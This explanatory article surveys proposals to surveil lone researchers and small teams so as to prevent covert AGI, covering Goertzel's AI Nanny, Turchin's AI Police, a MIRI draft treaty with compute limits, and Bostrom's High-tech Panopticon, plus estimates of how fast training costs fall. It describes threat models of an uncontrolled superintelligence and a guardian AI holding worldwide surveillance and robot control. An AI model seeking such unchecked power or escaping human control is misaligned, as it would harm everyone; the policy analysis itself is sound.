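# Surveillance of individual researchers and small teams to prevent covert AGI

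## Why would a ban on rival AGI projects reach individual researchers?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, unlike a narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, such as chess. Superintelligence means an AI far better than people at nearly all of that work. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of ideas for handling the danger, notes that most writers on superintelligence describe it only informally.

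Several companies are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. Some researchers expect a catastrophe if they succeed, because nobody yet knows how to give a machine goals that would stay safe once it was much smarter than its makers. One response is a ban, which gives someone the job of preventing anyone else from building these systems. This job is called the blocking mandate. Whoever holds it has to find forbidden projects before they finish, including covert projects, which their builders hide from the enforcer.

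How hard that is depends on what it takes to build an AI. Developers make current models by training them. During training, computers process an enormous collection of examples and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, until its answers improve. A model can have hundreds of billions of these numbers. Running the finished model doesn't change them. Training and running a model both use compute, or computing work, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the resources to develop such a system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Noticing a project of that size doesn't require surveillance of individuals.

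Small projects may not stay so far behind, though. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Some developers also publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. The best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A lone researcher can therefore start from a model that another developer spent heavily to train.

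### A guardian AI as enforcer

One proposal hands the mandate to a machine. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to hold off the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence past the human level, until people had worked out how to make it go well. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a guardian AI for the purpose: a powerful AI with a limited protective task. His "AI Nanny" would have

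- general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes;
- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and in physical space;
- control of a huge contingent of robots, with links to home automation, robot factories and self-driving cars;
- a design that makes it choose whichever actions it calculates will best serve an explicit set of goals.

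The nanny's preset goals include strong inhibitions against rewriting those goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. The nanny would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misread its instructions, and it would cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. The blocking mandate, another of the preset goals, requires the nanny to keep anyone from developing a technology that could stop it from pursuing the rest.

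Small groups were central to his argument. He gave four premises he called empirical: halting technological progress is not practical; individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources; humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide; and an AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. His fifth premise, which he called normative, was that a permanent or very long restraint on technology is undesirable. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining forces with terrorists. When critics objected that the surveillance would be too hard to build, he replied that the technology was already advancing fast for more ordinary reasons. His journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*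 (2012), also allowed for a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin kept the surveillance but replaced the superhuman mind with a narrow AI, arguing that a superintelligent guardian would bring back every control problem it was meant to postpone. The narrow AI would be powerful because it had vast amounts of data, and a nuclear superpower's intelligence service would control it. Once the superpower had a decisive advantage over all other states and knew it, it would take over the world, set up a global "AI Police", and either ban advanced AI research or let it advance slowly along some safe path. Turchin wrote that he was not recommending this plan, only describing the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, and that carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral.

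Individual researchers are an explicit target of the AI Police. The system would identify researchers and companies doing banned work and look for early signs of dangerous activity. Its operators would install monitoring tools in every research centre capable of banned work. Turchin's example was New Orleans, where police used software from the data-analysis company Palantir to identify potential criminals from their social network activity and then monitored them more closely. He wrote that the AI Police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but with "no blind spots". He thought that even a peaceful United Nations committee for preventing global risks would need something like it.

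### A treaty between states

Other proposals leave the mandate with governments, and the most detailed of them aims to require far less surveillance than Turchin's. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote a full draft treaty. Under their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that every other country is pressed to join, and each verifies compliance independently. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist yet.

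The draft defines superintelligence by its ability to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so Scher and colleagues set their limits in terms of compute.

| Activity | Rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, listed methods only |
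| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the treaty | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents of AI chips together or networked | Only at declared, monitored sites |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would come near the limit. The limit also makes a banned training run impractical for anyone who stays under it. On the drafters' assumptions about realistic use, sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would pass the lower training threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for a ban.

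By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models, many of them with open weights, had already been trained with more compute than the draft would permit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using these existing models, so the draft separately limits training them further.

A ban would reach individual researchers because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that this compute falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP closes in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). A capability that now requires a banned training run would then need no permission, and sixteen chips could produce it in a week. They warn that if the trend continued, ordinary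 consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it worked.

So the draft treaty restricts research instead, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, decentralised training that would escape monitored sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. If the treaty body prohibits a line of research outright, the draft also forbids funding, teaching or publishing it.

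To enforce such a rule, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were now working close to them, and the coalition would monitor their employment. It would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. A later proposal, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), adds lie detection, sting operations and intelligence work to identify individuals likely to break the ban. The scheme of Scher and colleagues would monitor some researchers to avoid having to monitor everyone's home computer.

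### The argument in five steps

The guardian and the treaty have little in common except that both respond to the worry that a small actor, meaning a lone researcher or a team of a few people without a large data centre, might one day do what now takes a large company. None of these writers gives the full argument from that worry to the surveillance of individuals, though Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis makes a similar argument about destructive technologies in general. Applied to AGI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

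1. The holder of the mandate must stop every rival project.
2. A dangerous system will one day need only modest hardware.
3. Someone will then try to build one.
4. Controls on chips and information will not stop them.
5. So the holder of the mandate must watch people.

The prediction that hardware needs will fall so far is an empirical claim about technology. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, one way AGIs could suddenly multiply is through a conceptual breakthrough that lets AGI run on far less hardware. Scher and colleagues describe three routes to training with less compute. The first is the steady threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which would at least give plenty of warning. The second is a single invention that brings a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two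 years of ordinary progress. The third is an approach other than present-day deep learning, which might succeed with little compute from the start.

Whether someone would try is also an empirical question, about human motives. Goertzel granted that it was not obvious why his young scientists would ally with terrorists. But the builder need not be malicious. Under the draft treaty, enforcers would assume that any unauthorised AI development above the training limits was aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer intended, so someone acting out of curiosity or ambition would still be a violator.

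The claim that other controls would fail is also empirical, and concerns what enforcers can find and keep secret. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate and clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They acknowledge that much of the relevant know-how has already spread through the private sector, and say that work on alternative kinds of AI might involve only "a few researchers and commonly available hardware".

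The demand to stop every rival is different because it depends on how the mandate is worded. Goertzel's AI Nanny must prevent technologies that threaten its other goals, so it might leave a weak rival alone. Turchin's AI Police must prevent dangerous AI research anywhere in the world. Scher and colleagues are the strictest, writing that a breakout to superintelligence by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They base this on the empirical belief that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. But a legislator who shared that belief could write a weaker mandate, such as one to delay superintelligence or to stop as many attempts as possible within certain limits on policing.

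The mandate's wording also affects whether enforcement reaches individual researchers. If the mandate allows no failures, chip controls leave some people able to build the system, and watching those people would catch what the other controls miss, then the enforcer has to watch them. If the mandate requires only reasonable efforts, the enforcer may not go that far. The draft treaty contains both standards. Its first article obliges each state to prevent all development of superintelligence within its borders. For chips in lots too small to count as a cluster, states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect anyone assembling a larger stock. The treaty imposes no duty to carry out surveillance, since its drafters expect governments to spy on potential violators for their own security anyway.

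## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis say about watching everyone?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins a general argument about destructive technologies by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn a black ball yet to luck, and nobody can put a ball back after drawing it.

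The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, which Bostrom describes by three features:

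- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

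### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

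Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. Suppose the US government then banned nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. The expelled physicists would wonder why, and some would guess right and tell their colleagues. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. Once the secret was out, the government could confiscate glass and batteries, but broken glass would lie around for years and some people would hide their batteries. People who just wanted to see what would happen, extortionists and nihilists would destroy many cities.

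Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. The more destructive a single use is, the harder the technology can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A small team's AGI that grew into an uncontrolled superintelligence would be more like the pathogen, because one success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

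### Why policing is left

Several other measures help against particular technologies. Bostrom argues that none of them is a general solution.

Secrecy can at best cause a delay, since other people can rediscover what censors hide. Warnings can also attract people to the thing they warn about. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this happened with AI. He writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that early talk of the dangers seems to have inspired several power-oriented people to found what became the leading AI companies.

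Controlling materials works for plutonium but fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. Today's AGI projects use thousands of specialised chips, so material controls can work on them too. That would change only if ordinary computers became sufficient to build AGI.

Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual because its members would act even if they were certain to be caught and punished. Caution fails because one actor's care doesn't stop another from being careless or malicious. Stopping all invention everywhere is hardly realistic, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives won't be enough either, because with some technologies a single willing person could cause a catastrophe.

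That leaves preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop a forbidden act before they complete it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000, and civilisation could not survive if each of them destroyed a city. States would need to be able to intercept anyone who began preparing such an attack.

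A single state that refused to set up continuous surveillance could defeat the whole system. If a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom says, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of such surveillance or an equally reliable substitute. He likens a country that declined because its constitution guarantees privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it governed well otherwise. He therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to make every state take part. Under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose the scheme on all other states, much as in Turchin's plan for an AI Police.

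### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time. If the software flags something suspicious, the feed goes to a human "freedom officer" (both names are deliberately Orwellian), who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI systems and people check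 the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world population would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to around $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He expects that the system would save money overall at that price, by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. The $140 is hypothetical, and he does not estimate what the tags would cost, but he thinks the falling price of cameras, data storage and computing may soon make such a system affordable.

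He also mentions measures short of monitoring everyone. A state could make only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags, or keep people it only weakly suspects away from the necessary equipment. It could also imprison anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

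Bostrom argues for building such a system in advance because there may not be time to build it once a danger appears. Construction would take many years, and winning political support would take longer still, but the warning might last only days or hours. For example, a biology laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger looking for readers might explain how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Bostrom also doubts that governments would act quickly once a danger was obvious, since they have lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and disarmed only a little. A government might therefore build the full capacity and leave most of it switched off.

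Bostrom calls the result a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever later gained control of it could use it to impose totalitarian rule. He quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez about compulsory home cameras that the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but a later government could ignore it and use the cameras already installed. Bostrom suggests reducing the risk through "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

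Bostrom gives no verdict on whether mass surveillance would be a good idea overall, though many readers have taken his paper as a plea for it. One line in the policy summary encourages that reading, but it only describes what complete protection would require: to have a general capacity against such inventions, civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis provides one reason for surveillance, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he deliberately says almost nothing about the reasons against.

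He took the same position before the journal published the paper in November 2019. That April, a week after he gave a TED talk on the subject, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran an article titled *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. He told the reporter that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and he spoke of "massive risks".

### How well covert AGI fits

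Bostrom discusses a race to build superintelligence only in a note, where he classes it as a Type-2a vulnerability rather than a case of easy mass destruction. In Type-2a, powerful actors have incentives to do something that could devastate civilisation. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone more reckless. Bostrom's remedy for Type-2a is global governance, and he suspects that stronger domestic surveillance could make such conflicts worse. A small covert project is a different problem, with elements of his other types.

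| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Nearest AGI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, and it has a hidden, devastating risk | A physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter | A researcher wrongly believes the system is safe |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for a malicious few | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Someone builds an AGI in order to do harm |
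| 2a | A few powerful actors have incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | States or companies race to superintelligence |
| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Many people expect to gain from building AGI |

AGI development has the incentives of a Type-2b vulnerability. As Nielsen points out, everyone who can take part in creating AGI has an individual incentive to do so, even if the collective risk is enormous. But in a Type-2b case each person does only a little damage, so the authorities can let a few offenders escape and punish the rest afterwards. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no opportunity to punish anyone.

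The honest mistake does not quite match Type-0 either, because Bostrom reserves that type for accidents that would happen even if everyone were well coordinated. Under a ban, most people have agreed not to proceed, but the builder disagrees. This is closer to what he calls the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone and they judge the risks differently, someone will probably act even if nearly everyone considers it unwise, and the probability approaches certainty as the number of people grows.

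More people might try to build a forbidden AGI than would ever try to destroy a city, because curiosity, ambition and optimism are much more common than a wish to end civilisation. But curious and ambitious people usually have careers to lose, and the prospect of prison would put many of them off. Much of the reason for giving up on deterrence therefore doesn't apply to AGI. Deterrence may still fail against a builder who expects the finished system to cure every disease, or to put its owner beyond the reach of the police, and so never expects to serve a sentence.

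Public opinion is another difference. The hypothesis supports a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. Companies pursue AGI openly and have many investors and customers. A ban on AGI development would resemble the policing Bostrom has in mind only if public attitudes also changed.

Bostrom writes that the feasibility of this policing depends on how long the dangerous act takes, how observable it is, and whether anyone can distinguish it from behaviour that should stay legal.

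An enforcer would have more time to catch someone training an AI model than someone assembling a bomb from glass and a battery. Even the smallest training run that the draft treaty regulates would take sixteen H100s about a week, and the builder must develop a method first. But that time runs out when training ends, because the builder can then copy the weights elsewhere. And someone who starts from open weights can skip most of the training.

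Monitoring that stays outside the home could easily miss a small training run, which from outside is just a computer running in a room. Bostrom notes that the Panopticon would not need to break encryption, because its cameras would record everything people type and everything on their screens. Such a camera might catch someone writing the training program.

Telling the project apart from innocent work looks hardest. An officer who knows how to build the glass-and-battery bomb can recognise one on a table, but students, hospitals and hobbyists train neural networks all the time. The draft treaty's compute limits would stop helping once a dangerous run needed no more compute than a harmless one. Monitoring software could look for particular forbidden methods, but it would need a description of them, which a covert builder would want.

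Enforcement might be easier when a dangerous technology first appears, because it often requires skills and equipment that only a small, identifiable group has. Bostrom suggests that screening this group could gain a few years. If the first people able to build AGI all worked for a handful of companies, an enforcer could start by vetting those companies' staff, without watching the general public.

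### Other ways to make the world safer

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, offers two "modest proposals" that he regards as additions to the framework. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as nearly random. He would rather map the possible technologies in advance, like the technology trees in strategy games, so that people could find the black balls in Bostrom's urn and leave them there. He compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who doesn't know every part in detail but clearly understands which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

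Bostrom already concedes part of this. He allows that the balls might have textures that give a clue to their colour, and he favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. But risk assessment reduces the danger only if it leads to some other measure, and it can add to the danger by showing people where to look. An enforcer might learn from a map of AI research which discoveries would bring AGI within reach of a home computer, but a covert builder could learn the same thing from it.

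The other proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who live under it, an effect he names after Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković recommends opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalising people they have damaged. He also fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually leads to totalitarianism, which produces more people who want to destroy civilisation. His evidence is the novel and general scholarship on totalitarianism, and he does not measure the size of the effect.

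Bostrom can reply that, by his estimate, halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would need one destructive person, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation, so he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one person to well beyond the residual's actual size, *n*. Then the chance that *n* people are enough is proportional to log *n*, and halving *n* reduces that chance by the fraction log 2 / log *n*. For 8,000 people this is 0.30/3.90, or about 8 per cent.

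The same arithmetic weakens the vicious circle. If surveillance doubled the residual from 8,000 to 16,000, Type-1 risk would rise by about 8 per cent, which even moderately effective policing could outweigh. Neither calculation covers most of the danger from AGI, because many of its likely builders don't want to destroy anything.

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) favors speeding up all technological development. He argues that most dangerous technologies have antidotes, as engineered viruses have vaccines. If people draw several balls at once, the antidote is more likely to arrive before or alongside the danger, and drawing faster shortens any gap between them.

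But discovering an antidote doesn't make it ready for use. A malicious group might need to use a weapon only once, while the protection has to work everywhere. Bostrom adds that some vulnerabilities may last because protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or because destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances. Faster technological progress in general would also include faster algorithmic progress, which would let a small actor build AGI sooner.

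Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more selective about what to accelerate. In late 2023 he published an essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his approach "d/acc". The "acc" means acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quoted his complaint that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He later described d/acc to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, as a pro-freedom and democratic way of deciding which technologies to make.

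Bostrom also wants protective technology to arrive first, so the two disagree mainly about whether it would be enough. Nielsen observes that neither has worked out how to make markets provide the protection. Safety is largely a public good, and companies undersupply it because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they cause, perhaps through a danger tax similar to a carbon tax.

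How much defence could help against covert AGI depends on how capable the AGI is. Better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics could limit what a modest AGI could do in the wrong hands. It's much harder to name a defence against a superintelligence that could outthink the people who designed it. If one such system could kill everyone, Buterin's approach would come too late unless the defenders had an equally capable AI. A ban would deny them one unless it exempted a guardian. Someone who expects early AGIs to be weak, or to gain power slowly, has much more reason to rely on defence.

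### Would surveillance do more harm?

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Catherine Brewer (2022) assumes the best case for surveillance, a global system that is run by good people, works extremely well and has been democratically agreed to by the public. She still expects it to reduce free thought and eccentricity. She also worries that it would be a single point of failure, because people who trusted it would neglect other defences and be unprepared if it missed something.

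Then she drops the assumptions one by one. Bad rulers could use the system to stay in power, and destructive people would have a new reason to seek jobs inside it. An unreliable system would miss some catastrophes and harm innocent people. She thinks democratic consent is unlikely because each person would give up a lot for a small personal benefit. A catastrophe could also start in countries that stayed outside the system. She concludes that global surveillance is probably a bad idea as things stand.

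Bostrom could accept that conclusion without giving up his hypothesis. He is considering a world in which at least 15 per cent of humanity would otherwise die, and he expects that even people who are highly suspicious of surveillance would then want much more of it. The disagreement is partly about how likely that world is. But even then, a government able to prevent a catastrophe might use its new powers for something else, such as keeping itself in office, as Tabarrok warns. Structured transparency is meant to make such misuse harder, but Bostrom leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.

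Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept the Panopticon. He suspects there are other ways out, though he does not say which is most promising. He proposes a rival Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under today's weak governance. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it. To show how a danger could stay hidden, he imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand under a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Fires would be almost unknown there until someone learned enough chemistry to start one, which could then consume everything. He admits he has not done the detailed calculations.

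If surveillance turns out to be necessary, Nielsen would like it to be "provably beneficial", with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. He prefers this to the goal of provably safe AI, which he thinks works only if good actors build the AI. He argues that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, and better suited to prevention. He takes some encouragement from Apple, which knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen, yet seems to do people relatively little harm.

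Bostrom also hopes that better design could make surveillance both effective and hard to abuse. For AGI, though, a guarantee of liberty would have to cover the freedom to do most scientific work, which Nielsen considers worth protecting. To keep that guarantee, the watchers would need a way to tell the few AI projects that the ban forbids from the very many that it allows.

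## Could a lone researcher or a small team build AGI?

Today's leading models are far beyond what a small actor could train from scratch. Published estimates of how fast this barrier is falling imply that such models could come within reach in anywhere from less than two years to several decades.

A small actor has three possible routes to AGI. It could train a system from scratch on a few chips, which would require algorithmic progress to cut the necessary compute by a very large factor. It could download open weights and improve them, which would save most of the compute but depend on what other developers release. Or it could discover a new method that needs little compute.

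### Training from scratch

Eight H100s fit in a single server and cost about $250,000. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 per cent of their rated 989 trillion operations a second. In a year, the eight chips perform

8 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²³ FLOP.

At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take the eight chips thirty years. Nobody knows how much compute the first dangerous system would need, but suppose, for illustration, that it would take 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The eight chips would need a thousand years, so a builder who wanted to finish in one year would need methods a thousand times as efficient.

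Large savings have happened before. In 2019, OpenAI trained its model GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a training program that anyone can download, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours on eight H100s, for $73. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, discusses the comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down into

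- a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware;
- a factor of 5 from better learning algorithms;
- a factor of 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips;
- a factor of 8 from better training data.

Excluding savings from cheaper hardware, the gain is a hundredfold in seven years, or about 1.9× a year. A thousandfold gain at the same pace would take ten and a half years. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and offers the breakdown only as a sanity check. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so progress in reproducing it may be weak evidence about much larger systems.

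### How fast is the requirement falling?

In the best-known study, published in 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. It excludes post-training, in which developers teach the model skills such as following instructions and reasoning at length.

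A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty, got a much higher figure from models released between 2023 and 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, with post-training included. For each of several scores on an index of benchmarks, the researcher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line fell by 16× a year. An average weighted by the researcher's own judgement fell by about 60× a year, which would halve the compute needed every two months. The researcher forecast a fall of 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

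Catch-up progress matters a great deal here because a small actor only needs to reproduce a dangerous capability cheaply, not develop it first. But the evidence is thin. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews estimates of pre-training progress that range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including error bars. He points out that lines fitted through a handful of models sometimes imply absurd rates, such as 30,000× a year. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×, though he says it might change from day to day.

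A controlled experiment gives a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models from scratch on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer recipes and newer data together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, and most of the gain came from the data. This approach doesn't require guessing how much compute a company used. But the experiment leaves out post-training, synthetic data and any method that helps only in larger models, so it probably underestimates overall progress.

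The table shows how long the thousandfold gap in the example would take to close at each rate. The last column shows the time for the hundredfold gap between the draft treaty's two thresholds for new models.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years to close a gap of 1,000 | Years to close a gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12× | A tenth of the 3× pace, on a logarithmic scale | 63 | 42 |
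| 1.57× | Small-scale experiments by Patel and Han | 15.3 | 10.2 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, for 2012 to 2023 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 10× | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 16× | Median line in the MIRI analysis | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 60× | Weighted average in the MIRI analysis | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The wait in years is log(gap) / log(yearly rate), so it depends much more on the rate than on the starting guess. If the dangerous system took 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, the wait at 3× a year would grow by only 2.1 years. Computing performance per dollar has also been rising by about 1.3× a year, and a builder with a fixed budget who benefited from both trends would close the thousandfold gap in about five years instead of 6.3. A limit on the number of chips, measured in H100-equivalents, would remove the gain from cheaper chips.

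### Can the past rate continue?

The calculation assumes that whatever made training cheaper in the past will keep doing so at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It tries to explain the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, measuring how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the switch to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9× over the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlapped. Estimates from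 other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into units and a design called mixture-of-experts brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

The missing gains appeared in larger models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave a total gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022 account for 88 per cent of that gain. The Chinchilla correction showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text.

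Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. This offers an enforcer little reassurance, because the small training runs in their experiments used roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP, which eight H100s perform in about three seconds. In a year, the same chips could perform nearly eight times as much computation as the typical notable model of 2023 used. A covert project with that much computation would get the full benefit of the transformer.

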